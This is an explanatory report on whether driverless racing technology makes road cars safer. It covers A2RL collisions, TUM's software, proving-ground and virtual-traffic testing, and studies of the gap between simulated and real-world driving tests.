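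The closest thing to a documented transfer is the work of Christian Gerdes's group at Stanford University, which spent years developing road-based sports cars that drive themselves at the limit of grip. Subosits and Gerdes's *From the racetrack to the road* (2019) applies that work to emergencies. When an obstacle appears, their planner recalculates the car's path and speed together in less than 20 milliseconds, during which a car at 31 m/s travels about 60 centimetres. In tests with a real car, it avoided an obstacle that appeared suddenly when the car was already near the limit. Supporters of racing have this kind of manoeuvre in mind, and the test car was much like those people buy. But the tests were staged, so they show that the method works without showing how often it would prevent a crash in traffic.

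Gan and Labi give a second example, from the Toyota Research Institute. Inspired by drifting and rally driving, its researchers built a model predictive controller that can deliberately put a car into a slide and bring it out again, for use on hazards such as black ice. A route into production is easier to imagine because Toyota sells cars, but the controller is a research prototype and still far from a feature that customers can rely on.

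At the Politecnico di Milano, Sergio Savaresi leads both the PoliMOVE racing team and a project that put a self-driving Maserati on stretches of the 1000 Miglia, a historic Italian road rally, in 2023. The car drove on public roads with a person at the wheel ready to take over. People and engineering experience moved from one project to the other. But the drive did not test handling at the limit of grip, which would be unsafe on public roads, so it is better evidence that racing trains engineers than that racing algorithms make road cars safer.

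TUM has made its software easier to reuse. The software communicates with every car through the same interface, and a separate layer translates for each vehicle, which let the team drive a new race car autonomously within a few days. Hoffmann and colleagues have also published large parts of the software for developers of road vehicles to use, including the programs for tracking other vehicles, estimating the car's own motion and controlling the brakes. Publication alone does not show that those developers have used it.

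Gan and Labi write that confidence in an AV's ability to brake hard or swerve for a pedestrian comes from racing algorithms, and they call such "agile safety" a direct result of autonomous racing. But most of their examples describe what a production car "may" or "could" do, so the claim still lacks support. A better test would give the same road car two controllers, one from racing and one from an ordinary supplier, and stage the same emergencies on a surface new to both. The claim would gain support if the racing controller hit fewer pedestrian dummies.

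### Would better handling prevent many crashes?

One objection is that good drivers rarely need to drive at the limit of grip, because they notice hazards early and slow down. A US government survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 supports this. Investigators identified the last failure before each crash. Where that failure was the driver's, about 41% of cases were failures to notice something, for example because of distraction, and about 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Only about 11% were errors of execution, such as steering too far in a panic.

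These figures understate the value of handling, because a driver who enters a bend too fast has made a bad decision, but good control may still prevent a crash. Electronic stability control (ESC) works entirely at the limit of grip. When a car starts to slide, ESC brakes individual wheels to turn it back towards where the driver is steering. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that ESC would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles.

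People who race driverless cars are right that control at the limit of grip saves lives. But new cars already have electronic stability control (ESC), and a driverless car built on a modern road car inherits it, so racing has to offer something more. ESC can only help a car go where the driver steers, whereas driverless software can also choose a better path, as Stanford's planner does. The benefit will probably be larger on fast country roads, since few injury crashes in cities involve a single vehicle.

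Knowing the limit of grip may also be more useful than being able to drive at it. Suppose a car's sensors can see 60 metres ahead round a bend and the car takes half a second to react. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can safely approach at about 27 m/s (98 km/h). If the road is slippery and it can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car that overestimates the grip and approaches the slippery bend at 98 km/h will hit an obstacle blocking the road at about 69 km/h, even if its controller brakes as hard as the surface allows. A car with a mediocre controller but a correct estimate of grip would have slowed down before the bend.

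Gan and Labi make much the same point with an icy bridge, where a car should slow down before it reaches the ice. They also write that a 2% error in estimated grip can send a race car off the track. A road car with a normal safety margin can tolerate a far larger error, but it has to estimate grip on the first pass, from a few seconds of gentle driving.

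## What a closed track can and cannot reproduce of a public road

A racetrack strains a driverless car's sensors and computers in ways that are hard to simulate, but almost everything around the car is simpler than on a road. Race teams write software that relies on this simplicity, so some of the code used to win races at Yas Marina would be dangerous in a town.

Racing puts real strain on a car's hardware. The combustion engine and stiff chassis of TUM's car shook its motion sensors hard. If a sensor takes too few readings, a fast vibration can look like a slow movement in its data. At 100 readings a second, for example, a vibration that repeats 99 times a second looks like one that repeats once a second. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore took readings at a high rate and adapted their filters. A softly sprung electric taxi shakes its sensors much less, so a system that can handle a race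 car's vibration has some margin in a taxi.

Computing delay also matters more at racing speed. Matching a lidar scan to a map takes time, and the result gives the car's position when the scan began. At 70 m/s, a car moves 3.5 metres during a 50-millisecond delay. TUM's Kalman filter keeps a history of its estimates so that the software can correct for the delay. When satellite reception failed, the team found that map matching was about as accurate as the satellite receiver at its best. Map matching should also work for road cars when they lose satellite reception in tunnels and between tall buildings.

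Races on a closed track only partly reproduce the temperature changes and darkness of public roads. Hoffmann and colleagues list extreme temperature variations among the difficulties in Abu Dhabi, but the countermeasures they describe are for tyres and brakes, not electronics. A2RL held its November 2025 final at night, but on a floodlit circuit. Darkness mainly tests cameras, because lidar and radar supply their own signal, and an unlit lane would test cameras harder than a floodlit circuit does.

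A race also includes other cars whose plans are unknown, and a team cannot reproduce that uncertainty by simulating races against copies of its own software. TUM's engineers varied the settings of their simulated rivals but found that the copies still behaved in the same basic ways. The engineers suggest a simulator that all the teams could share.

| Condition | Racetrack | Public road |
|---|---|---|
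| Satellite reception | Fails on some stretches | Fails in tunnels and between tall buildings |
| Vibration | Severe | Usually milder |
| Other road users | A few race cars of one type | Vehicles of every size, cyclists, pedestrians, animals |
| Direction of travel | The same for everyone | Oncoming and crossing traffic |
| Right of way | Rules that every team programs in | Rules that people bend, break or waive with a gesture |
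| Instructions | Flags sent by radio | Signs, lights and hand signals that the car has to recognise |
| Layout | Stays the same for the whole event | Roadworks can change it overnight |

### Deleting everything beyond the track

TUM's filters keep about 2% of the lidar points, 4,000 out of 200,000. The team kept so few to speed up processing. It also shrank a published detection network until the network ran four times as fast with similar accuracy, which saved about 60 milliseconds. In that time a car travels about 4.2 metres at 70 m/s but 0.8 metres at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), so a car in a town would gain little from the smaller network and could process far more points.

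On a public road, software that deletes every sensor point beyond the kerb would miss people who are about to enter the road. Suppose a child runs towards the road at 3 m/s from 3 metres behind the kerb. A car at 30 mph takes about 18 metres to stop, if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². The software cannot detect the child for the first second, in which the car covers another 13 metres. To stop in time, the car would have to be about 31 metres away when the child starts running, instead of 18.

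The filter also simplifies recognition, because once the software has removed the walls, fences and grandstands, any remaining clump of points is probably a race car. On a pavement, a clump could be a bin, a dog or a person bending down. If 50 road users shared 4,000 points, they would get an average of 80 each, with fewer for distant ones. TUM's second method, which groups neighbouring points, might merge a cyclist with the bus beside them. The radar filter also drops low-confidence readings, which is reasonable when every target is a car, but pedestrians reflect radar more weakly.

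### Predicting rivals from the racing line

TUM's software predicts other cars by assuming that they want to lap as fast as possible. It calculates an ideal line and a speed for every point on it, then measures how the rival differs from that ideal. If $\lambda$ is how far the rival is from the line towards the edge of the track (0 on the line, 1 at the edge) and $\kappa$ is its speed as a fraction of the ideal speed, the prediction for each point $s$ ahead is

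$$n(s) = \lambda \, n_{\text{edge}}(s), \qquad v(s) = \kappa \, v_{\text{line}}(s)$$

where $n$ is the rival's distance from the line and $v$ its speed. A car that is 40% of the way to the edge stays at 40%, and a car at 90% of the ideal speed takes the next corner at 90% too.

When a rival strays far from this pattern, the software falls back on the race rules. The leader may follow its own line until the car behind is close enough, and far enough to one side, to count as overtaking. The leader must then leave the room that was there when the attempt began. In these cases the software assumes that a car ahead will keep a constant distance from the edge of the track. It ignores a car behind as long as that car stays inside a virtual cone stretching back from the software's own car, and takes account of it only when its position counts as overtaking. TUM sized the cone according to the distances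 in the rules.

None of this has a counterpart on a street. A car approaching a crossroads can leave by any of three roads, and the ideal line through the junction depends on which one the driver chooses. A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, but is least likely to stop halfway, which is the average of the two. TUM's software might take too long to stop ignoring a cyclist riding up the inside of a turning car, because the cone's size comes from A2RL's overtaking rules, which cyclists do not follow.

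Other racing software depends even more on repetition. *End2Race* (2025), a paper on small model race cars, notes that one existing predictor requires a car to follow a rival for a whole lap before trying to pass. A road car has no such chance to practise behind a cyclist. The paper also reports that in 720 runs, a conventional planner passed successfully 620 times and collided 77 times. Most collisions happened because the planner avoided only obstacles ahead and pulled back in before it was clear of the car alongside. This fault would be at least as dangerous when passing a bicycle.

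### A fixed map and no signs

TUM made its map by driving the circuit with lidar, correcting the places where the recorded path met itself, and aligning the result with satellite coordinates. Robotaxi companies map their streets too, but TUM's software treats the mapped edges as absolute limits, and its planner discards any trajectory that crosses them. On a road where workers have moved traffic onto the opposite carriageway, the software would reject the only open route and delete the lidar points from the workers.

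Race control sends a yellow flag to the race car as data, so the car doesn't have to recognise it by sight. A road car has to find a traffic light, recognise its colour and work out which lane it governs. Lidar and radar, which TUM used to detect other cars, cannot do this, so a road version would need cameras and a lot of software that races don't test.

A closed track reproduces only part of the problem of oncoming traffic. Two cars approaching each other at 31 m/s (112 km/h) each close at 62 m/s, so a car that detects the other 200 metres away has about 3.2 seconds before they meet. A race car approaching a stopped rival at 62 m/s has the same time, so racing is good practice for detecting objects at that distance. But it offers no practice in judging whether an oncoming driver who is overtaking will get back in lane, and TUM's predictor has no racing line for a car coming the wrong way.

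### Three collisions from behind

In each of A2RL's first three seasons, one car ran into the back of another. In the 2024 collision, during the attack-and-defend event, TUM's car hit a rival that braked for turns 6 and 7 earlier than TUM's software predicted. This could happen because the software scales the rival's speed to the ideal line and takes its braking points from that line too, so it does not account for a car that brakes early.

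The second collision decided the final of November 2025. James (2025) reports in *TUM retains title at A2RL Season 2 Grand Final* that Unimore overtook TUM in turn 6 before the end of the second lap, and that the two then raced less than a second apart at over 250 km/h. Halfway through the 20 laps, they caught Constructor, which was sixth and last. Unimore tried to lap it and hit its rear in the middle of a corner. Both cars left the track, and TUM took the lead and won.

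Reports differ on whether Constructor's car was slowing down. Particle.news' *TUM Retains A2RL Crown After Backmarker Collision Reshapes Yas Marina Final*, a news aggregator's summary, says it was, and adds that officials stopped the race with a red flag. James and Wilde do not describe the car as slowing. Marko Bertogna, who runs the Unimore team, said that even a human racing driver could not have avoided the collision. He may be right, but the reports don't give the cars' speeds or the distance between them, and as head of a team he has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

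A paper by Lambertini and colleagues, engineers at Unimore, explains that when a rival came within 15 metres behind, the rules required the car in front to give up the racing line and leave at least 3.5 metres free on the overtaking side. At 250 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in about 0.2 seconds. In the final, Unimore's car lost pace after it was forced off its ideal path, and it then had to yield in this way for four laps.

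The third collision happened at Imola on 5 September 2026. TUM's car had returned to the pits with a technical fault before the rolling start. Unimore led from pole position and PoliMOVE followed within a second, reaching 252.3 km/h, the highest speed of the race. Then a fault stopped or slowed Unimore's car, and PoliMOVE hit it from behind. It is unclear whether Unimore's car was still moving, because the organiser's press release, carried by City AM (2026), mentions both a "dramatic halt" and a "dramatically slowed" car. Neither car continued, and Kinetiz took the lead and won by almost 11 seconds.

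The organiser classified Constructor second, PoliMOVE third, Unimore fourth and TUM fifth, so third place went to a car that had crashed out. tbreak puts Unimore third and PoliMOVE fourth, but Al Zaabi, in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*, agrees with the organiser.

#### What the collisions have in common

In 2024 and 2026, and perhaps in 2025, the car in front slowed when the car behind had little time to respond. If the car in front slows from $v_0$ to $v_1$, and the car behind brakes just as hard but starts $\tau$ seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by

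$$\Delta = \tau \, (v_0 - v_1)$$

If two race cars slow from 70 to 40 m/s for a corner and the one behind brakes half a second later, the gap between them shrinks by 15 metres, the entire distance at which A2RL's rules require a car to yield. If the car in front stops, the car behind can avoid hitting it only if it was following by more than its braking delay of $\tau$ seconds. At Imola, a gap of a full second might have been enough, provided that Unimore's car braked no harder than PoliMOVE's could. But a gap described as "within a second" could be much shorter, and the reports don't give the leader's rate of braking.

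On a motorway, a driverless car can avoid most collisions like these by keeping its distance. At 31 m/s, a two-second gap is 62 metres, and a half-second delay uses only 15.5 metres of it, even if the car in front stops. A race car that stayed two seconds back would never overtake. The number of rear-end collisions in A2RL is therefore a very poor guide to how often road cars would have them.

The mistaken expectation behind TUM's crash is more relevant to public roads, especially at junctions and crossings, where a car can't simply hang back. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a rival responds to what their own car does, so each trajectory the planner considers would lead to a different response. They suggest methods from game theory, which model each driver's choice as depending on the others'. A driver merging into a gap, or a pedestrian watching to see if a car will slow, also responds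 to what the car does.

Michael Sonderby runs SteerAI, an Abu Dhabi company that helped build A2RL's original driving software. He told Al Zaabi that the biggest challenge is how quickly software turns inputs into decisions. That may fit the Imola crash, but in 2024 TUM's software had a plan ready, and it was based on the wrong braking point. EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers* better describes the problem in both cases as what a system does when the situation ahead changes faster than its plan.

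### Dummies and virtual traffic

Proving grounds can reproduce some features of public roads that racetracks lack. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site, which has intersections and roundabouts. The researchers mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robot platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. The platforms and the test car carried precise satellite receivers, and each platform adjusted its movement so that the distance and speed were right when the test began. The system sent nothing to the car, which had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

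The test car was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software at about 20 mph. It passed all ten tests, five in which the dummy car turned left across its path and five in which the dummy child crossed the road away from a crossing. Liu and colleagues present these as a demonstration of the method, which is sensible because five passes in each situation are weak evidence. If the tests were random samples of a situation, a car that failed 45% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all five.

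Dummies become impractical when a test needs a whole street of traffic. Mixed-reality testing uses a simulator to supply the traffic instead. The simulator copies the real car's position into a virtual town, moves the virtual cars in response, and sends their positions back to the real car's software. Roborace similarly added virtual obstacles to real circuits for sport. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a real Audi A3 at Mcity that exchanged information with virtual cars in real time.

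A virtual car reflects no laser pulses, so lidar cannot detect it. Mcity's system can add virtual cars to the real car's camera images, but in their own track tests Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the software an exact list of surrounding objects. Virtual traffic of this kind therefore tests a car's decisions among many objects but not its ability to detect them, which dummies can test with a few objects. Collisions with virtual cars cause no damage. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light and the real car braked but "hit" it in a physically empty intersection.

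### How to make rare crashes common

Adding virtual traffic would not by itself make testing much faster, because ordinary traffic is mostly uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the virtual drivers to behave dangerously at chosen moments, then corrected the result to account for the added danger.

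The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Let $x_i$ be everything that the virtual drivers do in test $i$, $P(x_i)$ the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and $q(x_i)$ its probability in the more dangerous test traffic. With $A_i$ equal to 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, the estimated crash rate over $n$ tests is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

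Suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 ordinary encounters, and the test traffic does so in one of every ten. Each crash that follows a sharp cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test encounters produce five of these crashes, the estimated rate is five per million ordinary encounters. At that rate, a tester in ordinary traffic would see one such crash every 200,000 encounters on average.

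The difficult part is choosing when the virtual drivers should make dangerous moves. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In ordinary traffic, almost every moment is safe and contains no useful information about crashes, so they deleted the safe moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, in which the network was trained to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

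The main experiments rewarded tests that made the crash estimate more precise. The target was a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. Reaching it with ordinary traffic takes about $(1.645/0.3)^2 \approx 30$ crashes. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the test car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres, so an ordinary simulation needed 190 million drives.

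| Setting | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
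| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln saloon drove among virtual cars at Mcity and on a 4 km track at the American Center for Mobility, both in Michigan. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. A racing team could complete 117 short tests, so it could use this method to estimate crash rates statistically on a closed track.

But the estimate's accuracy depends on $P$, the model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because on average it gives the same answer as a simulation of ordinary traffic, though that simulation may not match a real road. Suppose that half of a car's estimated crashes involve someone running a red light, and that real drivers do this twice as often as the model's. The true crash rate is then 1.5 times the estimate, however many tests the team runs. If the model gives some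 behaviour zero probability, the estimate leaves out any crashes it causes. The experiments also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not weather or other conditions.

### Autoware's results

Liu and colleagues later checked the traffic model against real crashes. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, and the mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. This is a useful check, but errors in different behaviours could cancel out in the total crash rate. It also covers only traffic among human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

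They then tested a recent version of Autoware in two ways. The first was like a driving test, with 14 basic skills and several levels of difficulty for each. Autoware passed six of the skills in simulation, where passing meant completing every run without a collision. The table shows eight of the 14 and whether a race normally includes anything similar.

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision | Occurs in racing? |
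|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in from the next lane | 0% | Yes |
| Following the car ahead | 0% | Yes |
| Car drifts over from the next lane, same direction | 0% | Yes |
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 0% | No |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 46% | No |
| Oncoming car turns left across the road | 56% | No |
| Oncoming car drifts over the centre line | 71% | No |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 79% | No |

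In tests at city speeds, Autoware had no collisions in the three situations closest to racing, so a developer who had tried only those three would have seen no crashes. Its driving still had faults. It usually over-reacted to cars cutting in, but Liu and colleagues rated it as aggressive in the first phase of about half the runs in which a car drifted over from the next lane. After a pedestrian had left a marked crossing, it usually waited several seconds before moving. Commercial robotaxi software is probably much better, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the percentages are weak evidence about Waymo.

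In the second test, Autoware drove around a simulated Mcity about 3,500 times, among virtual drivers who occasionally drove dangerously. The corrected estimate was about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Many crashes happened because Autoware, when it had right of way on a roundabout, did not slow for a driver who was clearly about to pull out, and reacted only when the other car was in its path. TUM's software also uses right-of-way rules to predict what rivals will do. This is safer on a circuit, because every team has programmed its car to obey those rules.

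Autoware made the opposite mistake at traffic lights. It stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a crossing car through, even though that car had a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. A third fault appeared only when another car entered a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car running Autoware. The software changed the car's path and then froze. Nobody had designed a scenario to find this fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

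### Human behaviour that nobody scripted

Virtual traffic can expose faults that its designers did not anticipate. In Feng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, three virtual cars boxed in the test car and caused a crash, although no engineer had planned the manoeuvre. Every tenth of a second, each virtual driver could change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 rates of braking or acceleration. The drivers could combine these actions in many ways, but they could not reverse after missing a turning, open a door into traffic or wave a pedestrian across.

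Neither test dummies nor race cars reproduce the range of human behaviour on a public road. The dummy pedestrian near Paris looked towards the car before it crossed because engineers had programmed it to. On a racetrack, every car competes to win under the same rules, whereas drivers on a public road may be lost, drunk or looking for a parking space.

One remedy is to put people into the test. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) argues that researchers still need to check their software with real participants, even though traffic simulators include models of human drivers, and describes a virtual-reality headset linked to a driving simulator for this purpose. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) combines physical vehicles, virtual ones and a car that a person drives from a simulator, all reacting to one another in real time. Participants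 can do things no programmer thought of. But they know that they are being watched and that a crash won't hurt them, so they may drive more carefully or take more risks than they would on a street. A few dozen volunteers are also unlikely to produce behaviour that occurs once in a million miles.

The alternative is to record people who are not taking part in a test. Mcity collects data for its simulations from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors classify each road user and measure their speed and direction. Over enough time, such records can capture very strange movements and how often they happen. They would still miss gestures such as the nod one driver gives to let another go first. They also come from streets where nearly every car has had a human driver, so they may not show how people behave around driverless cars.

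## How well simulation predicts what happens on a track

Simulation is good at finding situations in which a driverless car may fail, but passing a simulated test does not prove that the real car is safe. The difference between a simulated test and the same test in reality is called the simulation gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), this gap can give developers false confidence when the simulator is gentler than reality, because the car passes tests that it would fail on a track. It can also cause false alarms when the simulator is harsher, and engineers then spend time on faults that the real car does not have.

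### Where the simulation gap comes from

Near the handling limit, the tyres matter most. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, simulated a lap that TUM's car had driven at Monza in June 2023, at up to 267 km/h. They kept the original planned path and control software, and ran eight versions of the simulated car 30 times each. They then compared each version's largest deviation from the path with the real car's.

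In predicting how far the car would stray from its intended path, the most detailed version of the simulation was wrong by about 0.1 metres on average. Versions with altered tyres, or with one wheel per axle instead of two, were wrong by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, an error of over 40%. Except for the version with 10% less tyre grip than the engineers' best estimate, the simulations tended to underestimate how far the car strayed, so a team relying on them would have thought its controller better than it was.

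The team had no data for the real tyres. It started from the figures for a high-performance road tyre and adjusted them until the simulated car behaved like the real one, so some of the agreement comes from this adjustment. The team also had only one real lap to compare with the simulation.

Sagmeister and colleagues then simulated the lap at other speeds. In the fastest laps, a 10% change in grip affected the car's path more than 18 times as much as any simplification of the model did. In gentle laps, the change in grip mattered less than any of the simplifications. Leaving out the delays in the steering, engine and brakes affected the result at every speed. The developer of a city taxi should therefore probably worry about those delays before the exact grip.

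An emergency stop shows how a small error in grip can change the result of a test. Suppose that a simulated car brakes from speed $v$ and stops just short of an obstacle. If the real road offers less grip by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the real car hits the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = v\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

If a simulated car brakes from 31 m/s (112 km/h) and stops at an obstacle with no distance to spare, a real car with 10% less grip would hit it at 35 km/h, and one with 1% less grip would hit it at 11 km/h. Passing a simulated test by a thin margin is therefore very weak evidence that the real car would stop in time.

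Simulated sensors are another source of error. Real camera images contain noise and sudden changes of light that simulated ones often lack, and a simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 105 dealt with perception but only seven with how a car works out its own position, although a jump in the position TUM's car received from satellites helped cause it to spin at Indianapolis in 2021.

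Timing can change a result even when the simulated world stays the same. Driving software consists of many programs that run side by side, and if one finishes late, the next works with older data. When Sagmeister and colleagues repeated one simulation 30 times with identical settings, the results varied, partly for this reason and partly because the controller's mathematical solver did not always return the same answer. A simulation on an office computer may also miss delays that occur on the car's own computer, or faults like the freeze in Indiana's message-passing software that caused its crash at Indianapolis.

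Even with perfect physics and timing, a simulator would still need to predict what other road users do. Simulated pedestrians, for example, follow a script or a statistical model. Improving one part of a simulator leaves errors in the others, so a very accurate lidar model is of limited use if the simulated cyclists don't behave like real ones.

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

The most informative early test of the gap between simulation and track used a full-size car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a three-dimensional digital twin of part of GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California with 19 miles of road. They drove around the site collecting lidar data and tens of thousands of photographs, then used these to model every kerb, sign and building.

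In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

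A program drew values from these ranges, ran each case in the simulator and recorded the closest approach. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead would have been at most 40 centimetres from the bumper. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The unsafe cases formed no simple pattern, so an engineer trying a few cases by hand could easily have missed them.

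The researchers tested seven cases at the real site. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Another two had been safe, as had similar cases. The other three were marginal, meaning safe in simulation but close to unsafe cases. The researchers ran each case several times with a Lincoln saloon, while a motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distances on the track |
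|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

Eight track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation. Five of them (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The other was a near miss at 1.94 metres, though the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away. Similar cases had failed in simulation, which was some warning, but an engineer who looked only at the distance would have thought this case safer than one of the two labelled safe.

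Five out of eight is a very small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ runs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the true share of simulated failures that would be unsafe on the track could be from about 31% to 86%, and the share of simulated passes that would be safe could be from about 70% to 99%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs and the eight runs came from only two cases. One of the five unsafe runs missed the 2.5-metre limit by just 6 centimetres.

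#### How closely the paths matched

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track.

The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch between two movements in both place and time. Two paths that differ by one metre at a single point, or by one second throughout, have a distance of one. By this measure, the car's real and simulated paths were about 5 to 11 apart, while repeated simulations of the same run were about 1 to 4 apart. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope.

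If these distances were small enough, a developer could use simulation to guarantee safety. Suppose a simulated car never comes closer than 5.95 metres to a pedestrian, and the real car is never more than 2 metres from its simulated position. The real car then stays at least 3.95 metres away. In the safest case that Fremont and colleagues tested on the track, the simulated car stayed 3.45 metres above the limit. The smallest mismatch they measured was about 5. The comparison is rough because the mismatch measure mixes metres and seconds, but it supports their conclusion that their simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees.

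The simulator was more useful for finding faults in Apollo. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A developer could start work on all three faults without knowing how often they would occur in traffic.

### Blurred images on a small car

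Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran many more paired tests by using a much smaller car, a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car. This open-source hobby car has a camera, and they drove it on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They also built a simulated copy of the car, room and track. Three neural networks steered the car, one at a time, and each could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, real or simulated.

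The researchers then made the task harder by altering the camera images as the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial patterns, which are small changes designed to make a network steer the wrong way. In all, they ran 642 one-lap tests, half of them on the real car.

With corrupted images, the simulated and real cars performed the same in 58% of 285 paired tests. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. With adversarial patterns, the two cars performed the same in 20 of 36 paired tests, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in the real images disrupted the patterns. The simulator therefore tended to understate the effect of corrupted images and overstate the effect of adversarial patterns, so no single correction factor could have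 fixed its results.

The experiment also shows why engineers have to test the whole car. The networks' steering commands had much the same distribution in simulation and on the track, but the real car took a less smooth path than the simulated one. An engineer who had checked only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

Stocco and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one on simulated driving and one on real driving. Some of the gap between simulated and real results may therefore come from differences between the two versions rather than from the simulator's physics.

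### Why a simulated failure proves more than a pass

The published counts for the corrupted images are enough to calculate how often a simulated result held on the real car. The figures in the first row are approximate because the published tables differ by a few tests.

| Result in simulation | Real car failed | Real car passed | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | About 181 | About 18 | About 91% |
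| Passed | 25 | 61 | 71% |

How often simulated results are repeated on a track depends partly on how hard the tests are. In the small car tests, where most of the corrupted images made the car fail, a simulated failure was a better guide than a simulated pass. At GoMentum, where almost all of the simulated cases were safe, 93.3% of passes were repeated on the track, but only 62.5% of failures were.

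More importantly, failures and passes in simulation differ in what they can prove. If a car fails in simulation and then hits a dummy on the track, the fault is real, however crude the simulator. To show that a car has no such faults, the developer would have to simulate every situation that matters and be sure that every pass would hold in reality, because one wrong pass would defeat the argument.

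In the GoMentum study, the simulator could have missed as many dangerous cases as it found, even if few of its passes were wrong. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. If 62.5% of these were also unsafe on the track, the simulator would have found about 16 dangerous cases. If just 1.3% of the 1,268 cases it passed were unsafe on the track, it would have missed about 16 more.

Of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, one (6.7%) was unsafe. Ten of those runs tested marginal cases, so the rate for ordinary passes is probably lower. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1.3% would take about 230 track runs with none unsafe, ten times as many as the researchers made in total.

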